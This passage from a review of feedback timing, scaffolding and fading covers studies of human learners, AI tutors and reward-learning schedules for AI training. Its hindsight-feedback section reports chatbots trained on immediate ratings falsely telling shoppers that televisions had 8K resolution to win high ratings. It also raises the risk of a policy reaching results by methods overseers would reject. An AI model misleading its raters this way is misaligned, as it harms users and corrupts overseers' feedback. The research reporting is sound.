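Studies have not always found this reversal. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) list several in which reduced feedback didn't hurt practice or full feedback didn't hurt learning, including the first experiment in Winstein and Schmidt's own paper. In Chen's *High Contextual Interference and Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results (KR)*, people learning to time a response to a moving stimulus remembered the skill better after feedback on 30% of attempts than on 70%, and their practice scores were no worse.

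Difficult movements may need more frequent feedback. Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998), in *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, found that frequent feedback helped people learn slalom movements on a ski simulator. One possible reason is that a person pushing a lever has only one error to notice, while a novice skier has many and may not know which matter. If so, withholding feedback teaches learners to detect their own errors, but only when they have a reasonable chance of finding them.

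### Performance and learning

In 1992, Schmidt and the memory researcher Robert Bjork drew a general distinction from these experiments between performance, which is what people can do during practice, and learning, which is the lasting change. Researchers can measure learning only afterwards, either with a retention test, which repeats the task after a gap, or with a transfer test, which sets a new task that needs the same knowledge. Schmidt and Bjork showed that a practice method can worsen performance but improve learning even when feedback stays the same. People who practise several movements in mixed order usually do worse during practice than people who master one movement at a time, but they do better later.

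In the same year, Robert and Elizabeth Bjork offered an explanation they called a new theory of disuse. In their theory, a memory has a storage strength (how well a person has learned something) and a retrieval strength (how easily it comes to mind at the moment). Practice scores reflect retrieval strength. Reviewing material adds more storage strength when retrieval strength has fallen, so a review helps more after some forgetting.

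This gives a second argument for delay, unrelated to dependence. A correction that arrives while the problem is fresh adds little to what the student has just done, but one that arrives a week later makes the student study the problem again. The guidance hypothesis implies that students benefit from the period without feedback, whereas the Bjorks' theory implies that they benefit from the late feedback itself. To use the first argument, one would need evidence that students had become better at judging their own work.

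### Delayed feedback in an engineering course

*Delaying feedback promotes transfer of knowledge despite student preferences* (Mullet, Butler and colleagues, 2014) tested delayed feedback in an undergraduate course on signals and systems at the University of Texas at El Paso. Students did weekly homework online and received the correct answers and detailed solutions either immediately after the deadline or a week later. Both groups got the same feedback, which many earlier classroom studies had failed to ensure. The exams used new problems on the same concepts, so they measured transfer.

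In the first experiment, one section of the course received prompt feedback and another received delayed feedback. Students had to open the feedback to get credit for the homework. The two sections did about equally well on the homework (83% and 81% correct), but on the exams the students with delayed feedback scored 92% and those with prompt feedback scored 84%. The experiment had only 24 students, and other differences between the sections could have affected the result.

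The second experiment, with 36 students, had a better design because each student alternated between prompt and delayed feedback from week to week. Delayed feedback again led to better exam scores. In both experiments the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

Delayed feedback may have helped only because students saw it closer to the exam and had less time to forget it. Mullet and colleagues checked this by comparing topics with a short gap between homework and exam to topics with a long gap. If recency were the explanation, the benefit should have shrunk over the longer gap, but it did not.

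| Experiment | Gap between homework and exam | Exam score, prompt feedback | Exam score, delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1–2 weeks | 84% | 92% |
| First | 3–4 weeks | 83% | 94% |
| Second, viewing required | 1–2 weeks | 67% | 81% |
| Second, viewing required | 3–4 weeks | 63% | 81% |

Students preferred prompt feedback, even though delayed feedback helped them more. In the second experiment, 90% of survey respondents strongly preferred prompt feedback and none preferred delayed feedback. Although they had tried both, 79% thought they had benefited a lot more from prompt feedback. A teacher who chose a schedule by asking students what worked would have chosen the less effective one.

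To prevent cheating, the system in this study withheld even the prompt feedback until the deadline. In the first experiment, the prompt group saw feedback an average of 4.1 days after doing the work, compared with 11.6 days for the delayed group. The study therefore compares a delay of several days with a longer one and has little bearing on tutors like Andes, which respond within seconds. Mullet and colleagues suspected that immediate feedback might work as well as delayed feedback, or better, when students work through a batch of similar problems in one sitting. They also cite a 1968 classroom study in which students scored higher on the final exam when they got feedback right after short tests rather than three days later.

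The study also doesn't show that students learned to catch their own errors. Most of the homework answers were already correct, so most of the feedback confirmed what students had done. Mullet and colleagues think the delay helped mainly by spreading study over a longer period, which is close to the Bjorks' explanation. Students may also have looked for answers elsewhere while they waited, in which case the delayed group received more feedback in total.

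Students in one section of the course were required to view the feedback, and they did so for 94% of problems. In another section, where viewing was optional, students opened the feedback for only 47%. The estimated benefit of delay was 0.57 standard deviations when viewing was required and 0.23 when it was optional, but the experiment was too small to establish that these benefits differed.

### The intelligent novice tutor

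A tutor can teach students to find their own errors by making that part of the exercise. *Fostering the Intelligent Novice* (2005) describes a tutor that Mathan and Koedinger built to do this. It taught people to write spreadsheet formulas, where a common mistake produces a correct answer at first.

Suppose cell B1 contains an hourly wage of 10, cell B2 is empty, and cells A3 and A4 contain the hours that two people worked, 5 and 8. A student types =A3*B1 next to the first person's hours and gets 50, which is correct. When she copies the formula down a row, the spreadsheet shifts both references and the formula becomes =A4*B2, so the second person's pay comes out as 0 instead of 80. She should have written =A3*$B$1, because the dollar signs keep the reference to the wage fixed.

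A conventional cognitive tutor would compare the student's work with an expert's solution and immediately flag the missing dollar signs in her formula. Mathan and Koedinger's tutor instead compared her with an "intelligent novice", someone who makes reasonable mistakes but checks the results and repairs them. It let her copy the formula and see the resulting zero. If she noticed the problem and fixed it, the tutor did not interrupt. If she tried to move on, it guided her through finding and correcting the error. Students who used this version understood the principles better and did better on tests of transfer and retention than students who received immediate correction.

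Mathan and Koedinger explicitly reject the interpretation that this result favours delayed feedback. They argue that designers should think less about when to give feedback and more about what counts as good performance. If good performance includes checking one's work, a tutor can respond promptly when a student fails to check it. The experiment also can't show that delay alone would have helped, because the students whose feedback was delayed practised diagnosing errors and the comparison group did not.

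This approach weakens the trade-off between fast correction and independence that the guidance hypothesis suggests, but it depends on errors having quick and visible consequences. A student can easily spot a zero in a pay column, but one who assumes too much in a geometry proof may finish without noticing anything wrong.

### Dependence on AI tutors

Chatbots have made the worry about dependence more urgent, because students can now get complete solutions as well as corrections. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, another used GPT Tutor, which had instructions meant to protect learning, and a third had no AI.

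During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the group without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. When the researchers took the AI away, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. The GPT Tutor students largely avoided this harm, but their advantage in practice did not carry over. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". Winstein and Schmidt reported the same reversal, with a far smaller gap between practice and test.

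A more recent trial reported harm, but it is harder to interpret. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026), Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors at the University of Maryland, with 2,379 students, to add an AI tutor to their courses or teach without it. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, by 0.90 standard deviations. About 74% of students' requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

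However, few students used the tutor. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access opened it, and about 40% of those opened it only once. If the tutor affected only the students who opened it, it would have had to lower their grades by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15), which is not credible. Access could have changed courses in other ways, for instance if instructors put less effort into other activities, but then the result would be weak evidence about dependence. Most instructors also left the software in its default mode, which gives answers directly. At the end of the term, only two were using the mode that guides students towards an answer.

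Trials with more teacher involvement have had better results. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classrooms built two of their four weekly lessons around Gemini's Guided Learning feature. These teachers set the goals and wrote the opening prompts, students worked in pairs, and the class then discussed the material. Scores on an independently designed test rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classrooms (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. Students who were already strong in mathematics gained the most.

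*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that when instructors designed their own uses of AI, students' exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations. Students could not get help from AI on these exams, which they mostly took with pen and paper under supervision. Help from a chatbot therefore doesn't have to make students dependent on it.

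None of these four trials tested the timing of feedback. Each compared AI help with no AI help, and the chatbots responded at once whenever students asked. GPT Base and GPT Tutor were equally fast, so the difference between them must have come from the kind of help they gave. The Maryland and Sierra Leone trials are even harder to compare, since they differed in the students' ages, the subjects, the software and the role of the teacher. The results suggest that students learn less when a tutor does the work for them, but a tutor can avoid doing the work without delaying its feedback.

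Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) come closer to testing timing in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*. They gave 334 university students a text to study for an exam. One group had no AI tutor, another had to read independently before using one, and a third could use it from the start. Students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to wait, the opposite of what we would expect if early access harmed learning by making students dependent on the tutor. But the restricted group was waiting for help with reading, which is different from feedback on an attempt.

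### Hindsight feedback

For AI systems trained on human preferences, the strongest argument for delaying feedback is that a system's advice can mislead whoever rates it. Liang and colleagues found that their shopping chatbots gave better advice when the ratings came after the outcome, and they also explained the effect formally.

They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. The foresight value is the benefit that people expect given what they believe after talking to the chatbot. The hindsight value is the benefit that a separate model of the world predicts without having seen the conversation. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and buying one is worth +1 if it has this feature and −1 if it doesn't. There is really a 10% chance that it does, but the chatbot's sales talk has convinced the customer that the chance is 90%. The two values are then

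$$V_{\text{foresight}} = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$$

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.8$$

Training on the foresight value rewards the chatbot for making the customer more optimistic. Training on the hindsight value removes this incentive, even if the world model is inaccurate. If the model's estimate of the chance were wrongly 30%, the hindsight value would be −0.4, which is too high, but the chatbot couldn't raise it by exaggerating. These numbers are invented, but the chatbots behaved similarly. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the options had it.

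Real consequences can take a long time to arrive, and letting people suffer bad ones to collect better labels would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the consequences, in a method they called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). The language model that played the customer also served as the world model, supplying the outcomes. It produced each label by choosing the better of two conversations. The team collected 10,000 comparisons for training in each of three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. They trained some chatbots by direct preference optimisation and others with a reward model and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows the results for one of the chatbots in the shopping setting. Both measures run from −1 to 1, and true benefit is scored as in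 the later trial with people.

| Training method | When the customer judged | Customer's rating | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimisation | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The chatbots trained on immediate judgements earned almost perfect ratings while leaving customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. PPO made this worse. Hindsight feedback lowered the ratings but made the advice useful. It still worked when the team replaced the large world model with the much smaller model they were training, although the true benefit under PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12. This supports the claim that the method can work even when the simulated outcomes are somewhat inaccurate.

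In the trial with 200 people, participants rated the two chatbots nearly equally until they knew the outcome. The average rating then fell to 2.65 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate judgements, but stayed at about 3.7 for the one trained with hindsight. Immediate ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot correlated with how much people had benefited, but there was no significant correlation for the other chatbot.

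Liang and colleagues then tested whether the effect extended beyond shopping. They took chatbots trained only in the shopping setting and ran them on standard tests for made-up information. The version trained with hindsight scored best, averaging 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate judgements. The hindsight version also did slightly better on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to suit the user's preferences. Training with hindsight therefore seems to have made the chatbots more honest on other tasks too, though the gains were modest.

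How long should a judge wait? Liang and colleagues proved a bound on how much the consequences that a judge has not yet seen can distort a comparison. If the judge sees $N$ steps into the future, and each later step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ as much as the one before it, the error is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r}-\underline{r})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar{r}-\underline{r}$ is the difference between the best and worst possible reward at any step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a difference of 1, the error is at most 3.1 after 10 steps, 1.1 after 20 and 0.05 after 50. Each extra step of waiting therefore removes less of the possible error than the one before. When distant consequences matter almost as much as near ones, $\gamma$ is close to 1 and the judge has to wait far longer for the same accuracy.

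The experiments were easy to simulate because the researchers had written a table of every product's features, so they could check whether a purchase met a requirement. Advice about a career or a medical treatment has no such table, and the adviser's influence on the outcome may be hard to separate from other causes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. Like outcome supervision, a judgement based on the result doesn't show which statement in a conversation was at fault. Hindsight feedback may also reward a policy for reaching a good result by a method that the overseer would not have approved in advance.

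## The case for giving less help as the learner improves

Step-by-step help suits people who are new to a task, while the worry that learners will become dependent on help applies mainly to those who could nearly manage without it. A tutor could therefore start with plenty of help and remove it as the learner improves. Educators call this temporary help scaffolding and its gradual removal fading.

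As a learner improves, a tutor can gradually reduce hints about what to do next or feedback on how an attempt went. Human tutors often reduce both together, so research on students tends not to distinguish between them. In the training of AI models, hints and feedback come from separate parts of the system, so developers can reduce either one alone.

### The contingency rule

David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term scaffolding in 1976, in a paper on how a tutor helped young children to build a wooden pyramid. They described a process that lets a child do something "which would be beyond his unassisted efforts". In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) stresses that the help is temporary. A parent judges, often without thinking about it, what the child can do alone, and helps with the rest. It would look strange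 if the parent kept helping after the child could manage alone.

In 1978, David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton tested a rule under which a tutor gives more help after each failure and less after each success. The help ranged from general encouragement to a demonstration. For example, if a child couldn't join two blocks after a spoken instruction, the tutor might hand her the right pair. If she then joined them, the tutor would give less help at the next step. Help therefore decreases as a child improves, because she succeeds more often, and increases again when she gets stuck.

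The experiment had only 32 children, eight for each of four teaching methods. The children whose tutor followed the rule did better than the rest by 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations. Even the lower figure would put the average child in that group above more than 99.9% of a comparison group. Few teaching methods have effects that large, but the study became one of the foundations of teacher training.

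Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* describes the first direct replication, which Nienke Smit and colleagues published in 2025. They rebuilt the wooden task, registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 285 children. Children whose tutors followed the contingency rule did no better than those who got demonstrations, spoken instructions, or a mixture that switched between the least help and the most. The statistical tests gave strong evidence that there was no difference, rather than merely failing to find one.

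The tutors in the replication kept to the rule 69% of the time, compared with 70% in 1978, so poor tutoring doesn't explain the result. The other three groups performed much as they had in the original study. Only the eight children in the 1978 contingent group stood out, and they had attempted the task far more often than the children in the replication. With so few children, that group may have been keener by chance.

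The replication is good evidence against adjusting help after every success and failure, at least with small children and a short task. It is much weaker evidence about fading help over weeks, as a student masters a subject. Smit told Hendrick that many of the children lost attention, and that three-year-olds varied widely in language ability. She also questioned whether every struggle counts as a failure. A rule triggered by failure requires the tutor to decide how long to let a learner struggle, and Wood himself had come to doubt that a tutor could know this in advance.

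### Faded worked examples and expertise reversal

Mathematics and science teachers often fade help by means of worked examples, which are problems with the solution written out. Suppose a student has to find the total resistance of a circuit in which a 9-volt battery drives three resistors in parallel, of 4.5, 18 and 72 ohms. There are three steps:

1. Divide the voltage by each resistance to get the currents, which are 2, 0.5 and 0.125 amps.
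2. Add them up to get 2.625 amps.
3. Divide the voltage by the total current, which gives about 3.43 ohms.

A beginner first studies the whole solution to a three-step problem. The next problem leaves the last step blank, the one after that leaves the last two blank, and eventually the student does all three.

The usual justification for reducing help comes from cognitive load theory, which holds that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. A beginner who has to search for a solution has little attention left for learning the method. A student who already knows the method can recall it as a single unit, so reading an explanation and matching it to what she would have done anyway takes extra effort. Help that serves beginners can therefore slow down advanced students, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect.

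Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025) pooled the experiments on this effect in *A cornerstone of adaptivity*. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more assistance, by about half a standard deviation, while those with more prior knowledge did better with less, by about 0.4 standard deviations. This is the best evidence that the right amount of help changes with skill. But most of these experiments compare novices with more advanced learners instead of following one group as it improves. They support giving different learners different amounts of help, but don't show when a tutor should start withdrawing it from a particular student.

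The expertise reversal effect also doesn't show up everywhere. In *Does Student Learning Rate Depend on Feedback Type and Prior Knowledge?*, Fleischer, Noglik and colleagues analysed the records of 61 new university students who used a chemistry tutor. They estimated how much each message of a given type changed the odds that a student would get a later step right. Confirmation that a step was correct raised the odds by 14% for students with low prior knowledge and 12% for those with high prior knowledge. Hints about the next step were associated with a 13% fall in the odds for the first group and an 11% fall for the second. Under expertise reversal, the hints should have helped the weaker students.

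These estimates are hard to interpret as effects of the messages, though. Students who struggle with a skill see more hints about it, so hints will be associated with poor learning even if they help. The confirmations nearly always followed correct steps, so counting them also counts earlier successes. Fleischer and colleagues acknowledge that differences in performance on particular skills may have distorted the results.

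A much larger study avoids this problem because a computer assigned the help at random. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) worked with a free online science tutor that shows a hint, a definition or a paragraph of explanation after a wrong answer. They estimated the effects of about 43,000 of these pieces of help, then had the tutor show every student the one that worked best on average for that question. In 166,000 live practice sessions, this improved results compared with a random choice.

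Next, they asked whether the system could do better by taking account of each student's ability, response times and other characteristics. For some questions, the same help did affect students differently, but the differences were often too small for a personalised choice to improve much on the best single choice for everyone. This is evidence against elaborate personalisation, but it only partly bears on fading, because the comparison included only students who had just got the question wrong and so left out those most likely not to need help.

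### Does fading improve learning?

Even if advanced learners need less help, a program that fades its help won't necessarily teach better than one that doesn't. Brian Belland and his co-authors have examined this in three successive meta-analyses of computer-based scaffolding in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and their answer has changed. *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2014) found that software that never faded its help was beneficial, while the average benefit of software that faded it on a fixed timetable was not distinguishable from zero. *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education* (2015) again found larger benefits without fading than with fixed fading, and advised designers to avoid fixed timetables.

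The largest of the three, *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017), covers 144 experiments and 333 outcomes. Scaffolding improved learning by 0.46 standard deviations on average. The benefit didn't depend on whether the help changed over time, or on whether the changes followed the student's performance, the student's choice or a timetable. So this analysis found neither the earlier disadvantage of fixed fading nor an advantage for other kinds of fading.

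This is limited evidence against fading, because designers rarely use it. Of the 333 outcomes, 12 came from software that only faded its help, and another 43 came from software that both faded help and added it back. About two-thirds came from software that did neither. The comparison is also between programs that taught different subjects to different students. A meta-analysis of this kind could easily miss a modest benefit from fading. Still, software without fading works well, even though many educators treat fading as part of the definition of scaffolding.

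An experiment at Arizona State University is a more direct test and concerns only feedback. Johnson, Reisslein and Reisslein (2015), in *Transitional feedback schedules during computer-based problem-solving practice*, taught 156 high-school students to analyse parallel circuits with the three-step method above. None had studied circuits before. Each student practised on four problems and received the same corrections and explanations, either after each step or only after the whole problem. Two of the four groups switched to the other schedule halfway through. The students then took a paper test of four similar problems without feedback.

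| When feedback came | Problems 1–2 (out of 6) | Problems 3–4 (out of 6) | Test (out of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step throughout | 3.71 | 4.68 | 9.49 |
| After every step, then after whole problems | 3.76 | 4.54 | 9.61 |
| After whole problems, then after every step | 2.27 | 4.08 | 8.30 |
| After whole problems throughout | 2.45 | 3.63 | 7.75 |

The students whose feedback faded did as well on the test as those who got it after every step, and significantly better than those who got it only after whole problems. The most useful comparison is between the two groups that switched, because they differed only in the order of their feedback. Both got feedback eight times, six times after a step and twice after a whole problem, but the group that started with the more frequent feedback scored 1.31 points higher out of 12. Students who started with frequent feedback also liked the lesson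 more and found its feedback more helpful than those who started with infrequent feedback.

Students with stepwise feedback did better early on partly because they saw the correct result of each step before using it in the next. The others could carry a wrong value for the current through the whole problem. By the third problem, the students whose feedback had faded no longer needed this protection, since they scored almost the same as those who still had it.

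The experiment had no later test, which is where the guidance hypothesis predicts that reduced feedback should help. Johnson and colleagues also list Winstein and Schmidt's 1990 experiment among those in which people learned movements better with faded feedback, given after every attempt at first and less often later. The 1990 result may therefore be due partly to the order of the feedback as well as its amount. The benefit of fading, like that of other forms of reduced feedback, hasn't carried over reliably to complex movements.

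For novices, fading seems to keep the benefits of frequent feedback while requiring less of it. In the circuit lesson, it cut the number of interruptions from twelve to eight without lowering test scores. That reduction matters little when a program gives the feedback but a great deal when a person has to.

### Label annealing

Overseers who train AI models are expensive, so developers have their own reason to ask for fewer judgements as training goes on. Christiano and colleagues did this with the method they called label annealing. After a first batch of comparisons, the system asked for labels at a rate proportional to

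$$\frac{c}{T+c}$$

where $T$ is the number of frames the agent has experienced so far and $c$ is a constant. In the simulated robotics tasks, $c$ was 2 million. The rate therefore fell to half its starting value after 2 million frames, a quarter after 6 million and a tenth after 18 million. Once $T$ is much larger than $c$, the rate roughly halves each time the number of elapsed frames doubles. Between 20 and 40 million frames, for instance, it falls from 9.1% of its starting value to 4.8%.

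In the Atari games, $c$ was 5 million, and the system lowered the rate in stages instead of continuously. If a run lasts 50 million frames, the formula puts about 29% of the annealed labels in the first tenth of training and about 25% in the second half. The first batch, which compared clips from an untrained agent, makes the schedule even more front-loaded. It consisted of 500 comparisons in the Atari games and a quarter of all comparisons in the robotics tasks.

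Frequent feedback matters at first because the policy learns from the reward model straight away. If the reward model is bad early on, the policy may pick up habits that it can't later unlearn. For the same reason, in the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on its first labels before they let the policy start learning. Feedback is still needed later because a better policy reaches situations that no overseer has judged. In Breakout, clips from an early policy mostly show missed balls, and labels on those clips give the reward model little information about how to clear the last few bricks.

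The team also gave late labels more weight by training the Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so a run with 5,500 labels eventually discarded the oldest 2,500. Without this limit, the few new labels about skilled play would have had little influence against thousands of old ones about clumsy play.

A teacher fades feedback because the student needs less of it, whereas label annealing is based on a guess that the reward model has already learned most of what it needs. Nobody expected the policy to become more independent, because the reward model still scored everything it did.

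Christiano and colleagues didn't compare a declining labeling rate with a constant one. They tested only the extreme case in which all labels come at the start, which did badly. They also couldn't follow their schedule exactly, because contractors worked at uneven rates. They blamed one contractor's departure from the schedule for a simulated hopping robot's irregular progress, but that was a single run.

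### Comparing schedules on an equal budget

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) made the missing comparison in *B-Pref*, a set of simulated walking and robot-arm tasks for testing methods that learn from preferences. The agent pauses at intervals for a feedback session, in which a teacher compares pairs of clips. The team compared three schedules with the same total number of labels. The uniform schedule used the same number in every session. The decreasing schedule used the same kind of formula as label annealing, and the increasing schedule used the reciprocal of that formula.

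Suppose there are 1,000 labels to spread over five sessions. If the size of a session is proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 for the decreasing schedule, and to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the increasing one, the sessions come out like this:

| Schedule | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Decreasing | 438 | 219 | 146 | 109 | 88 |
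| Increasing | 67 | 133 | 200 | 267 | 333 |

The schedules in the actual experiment differed slightly less. The decreasing schedule doubled the size of the first session and the increasing schedule halved it. In this example, the first session would have 400 labels under the decreasing schedule and 100 under the increasing one.

Over ten runs of each schedule, neither improved much on the uniform one in most tasks. Lee and colleagues described both as less effective than uniform sessions and suggested that a schedule that adapts to the agent's progress might do better. In their benchmark, choosing pairs that the reward model was uncertain about had a clearer benefit.

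The result casts doubt on the idea that early labels are especially valuable, but the test was easy. The teacher was a program that applied the task's true reward without error. Real overseers make mistakes, which the same benchmark showed could hurt performance badly, but the comparison of schedules didn't include any. The agents also used PEBBLE, an algorithm that explores widely before it receives any labels, so its first clips show a range of behaviour and even a small first session can teach the reward model something. Christiano and colleagues' agents began by moving randomly, so they may have depended more on a large early batch.

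All three schedules also spread the labels over several sessions, with the agent training in between. As long as developers do that, the exact slope of the schedule may not matter much, and a developer with a fixed budget could choose whichever schedule is easiest for the labellers.

### Withdrawing hints from language models

Since 2025, several teams using reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason have gradually reduced hints rather than judgements. A program checks the final answer to each problem, so judgements are easy to get, but a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

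In a common form of this training, the model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average for the group. If every attempt scores 0, the average is also 0 and nothing distinguishes one attempt from another. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one success in eight tries is

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

If each attempt at a very hard problem succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is only 0.8%, so the training run wastes nearly all its attempts on that problem. If including the first half of a correct solution in the prompt raises $p$ to 0.2, that chance rises to 83%, and the algorithm will usually have a success to reinforce. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why hints are valuable early on.

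If the hints never went away, however, the model might learn only to finish solutions that someone else had started. *UFT* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025) therefore gradually shortens the hint to zero, then continues training without hints. In *QuestA* (2025), a method for mathematics problems, the model first trains with about half of the solution in the prompt and then with about a quarter. *Scaf-GRPO* (2025) is closer to the contingency rule. The model first works alone and gets help only if it keeps failing on a problem. The help starts with a relevant concept and moves on to concrete steps if necessary.

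All three methods improved results on standard tests in which the model sees only the question, so the gains have so far lasted without hints. Students who practised with GPT Base, by contrast, did worse once they lost access to it. One likely reason the models kept their gains is that the algorithm reinforces whole chains of reasoning that led to a correct answer, so a model can't earn a reward just by copying the hint.

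It is less clear that fading itself causes the improvement. Most of these experiments compare training with hints to training without them, so they mainly show that hints make hard problems learnable. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) mixed hard problems that included the start of a solution with the same problems without it. What the model learned with help carried over to the unaided versions, even though the help didn't taper off. The model may only need to practise some problems without help, in any order.

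These methods also have the program mark every attempt throughout training, whether or not the prompt contains a hint. They are like a faded worked example, in which the student fills in more of the steps but still finds out whether the answer is right. The circuit experiment instead gave every student the same problems without hints and varied only the timing of the corrections.

Fading judgement for the policy itself would mean leaving more and more of its attempts unscored. A student can learn from an unmarked attempt by checking the answer or noticing that something looks wrong. In standard reinforcement learning, an unscored attempt doesn't change the policy, so the policy would learn nothing from these attempts unless developers also trained it to judge its own work.

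## The case for feedback when the learner is unsure

Feedback can be scheduled by how unsure the learner is, whatever the stage of training. People then put their effort into judgements that would change what the learner believes, rather than ones it could already have predicted. Fading, by contrast, assumes that the learner needs less feedback as training goes on, but that need can rise again when the learner meets something new. A student who has mastered linear equations is a beginner again at the first quadratic, and a policy late in training may produce a kind of answer that no overseer has judged.

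Giving feedback when the learner is unsure works only if there is a reliable sign of what the learner doesn't know. A student has to notice that she is stuck, and a training system needs a way to measure how uncertain a reward model's prediction is.

### Do students know when they need help?

A hint can save a student from pointless struggle, but it can also take away struggle that would have helped her learn. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. They reviewed experiments with cognitive tutors, found only partial answers, and considered the right balance an open problem.

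Hints on request let students decide when they have struggled enough, but Aleven and Koedinger found that students often failed to ask even after making several errors. In *Help Avoidance*, Almeda, Baker and Corbett examined how such students fared in a genetics tutor, using records from 72 undergraduates on one module and 52 on another.

To decide when a student needed help, they used the tutor's running estimate of the probability that she knew the skill. Cognitive tutors update this estimate by a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing. Let $P$ be the current estimate, $s$ the chance that a student who knows the skill slips, and $g$ the chance that one who doesn't know it guesses correctly. After an error, the estimate becomes

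$$\frac{P s}{P s+(1-P)(1-g)}$$

With $P = 0.5$, $s = 0.1$ and $g = 0.2$, one error lowers the estimate to 0.05 / 0.45, or about 0.11. The full method then raises it slightly to allow for what the student learned from the step. A student who continues without a hint while the estimate is low counts as avoiding help.

In both modules, the more students avoided help, the worse they generally did on later tests of what they remembered after a week, how well they handled new situations, and how well they learned new material. The relationship was strongest the first time a student practised a skill, and had vanished or reversed by the last practice opportunity. It was also stronger on the first attempt at a step than on the third. These are correlations, so students who avoid help may do worse for other reasons, but they don't support the idea that students should struggle for a while before asking.

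Part of the problem is that asking for a hint can seem to count against the student. The cognitive tutors treat a hint request as an error if it is the student's first action on a step, so in the example above the request alone would cut the estimate from 0.5 to 0.11. The student sees her skill bar shrink, and her teacher and classmates may see it too. In interviews, some students said they believed, wrongly, that each further hint would shrink the bar again.

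Students who know less are worse at judging when they need help. Almeda and colleagues cite a study in which students with more prior knowledge were more likely to ask for help after an error, and another in which weaker students mostly asked whether their answer was right instead of trying to understand the solution. Overload may partly explain this, since weaker and stronger students sought help equally well when researchers matched problem difficulty to each student's knowledge.

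Ido Roll and colleagues tried to teach students to ask for help more effectively. Their geometry tutor gave students feedback on their use of hints and helped them assess when they needed help. Students' requests moved closer to the researchers' model of good help-seeking, but the students did not learn more geometry. A second study added an instructional video and more support for self-assessment. The better habits carried over to new units of the course, but students again did not learn more geometry. Roll and colleagues suspected that managing their own help-seeking while solving problems had overloaded the students. Students may also request a hint at the right moment but not read or understand it.

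Letting the tutor, rather than the student, decide when to give help has had some success. One tutoring program for propositional logic predicted when students needed help and offered them hints they hadn't requested. Students who practised this way did better on the final test than a control group, and wrote shorter proofs in less time. The result suggests that an outside estimate of what a student doesn't know can be more useful than the student's own, though it is hard to tell from such a comparison whether the benefit came from better-timed help or from extra help.

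### Measuring a model's uncertainty

Developers can estimate a reward model's uncertainty by training several models on the same set of labels, starting each from different random settings or giving each a different subset. The models tend to agree where the labels determine the answer and differ where they don't. The system then sends the overseer the query, or request for a label, on which the models disagree most.

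The table shows three invented pairs of outputs and the probability that each of three reward models assigns to a person preferring A. The last column shows how much to trust each model after an overseer picks A, if all three were trusted equally beforehand.

| Pair | Predictions that A wins | Average | Trust after a label for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 60%, 33%, 7% |
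| Close | 0.52, 0.5, 0.48 | 0.5 | 35%, 33%, 32% |
| Settled | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

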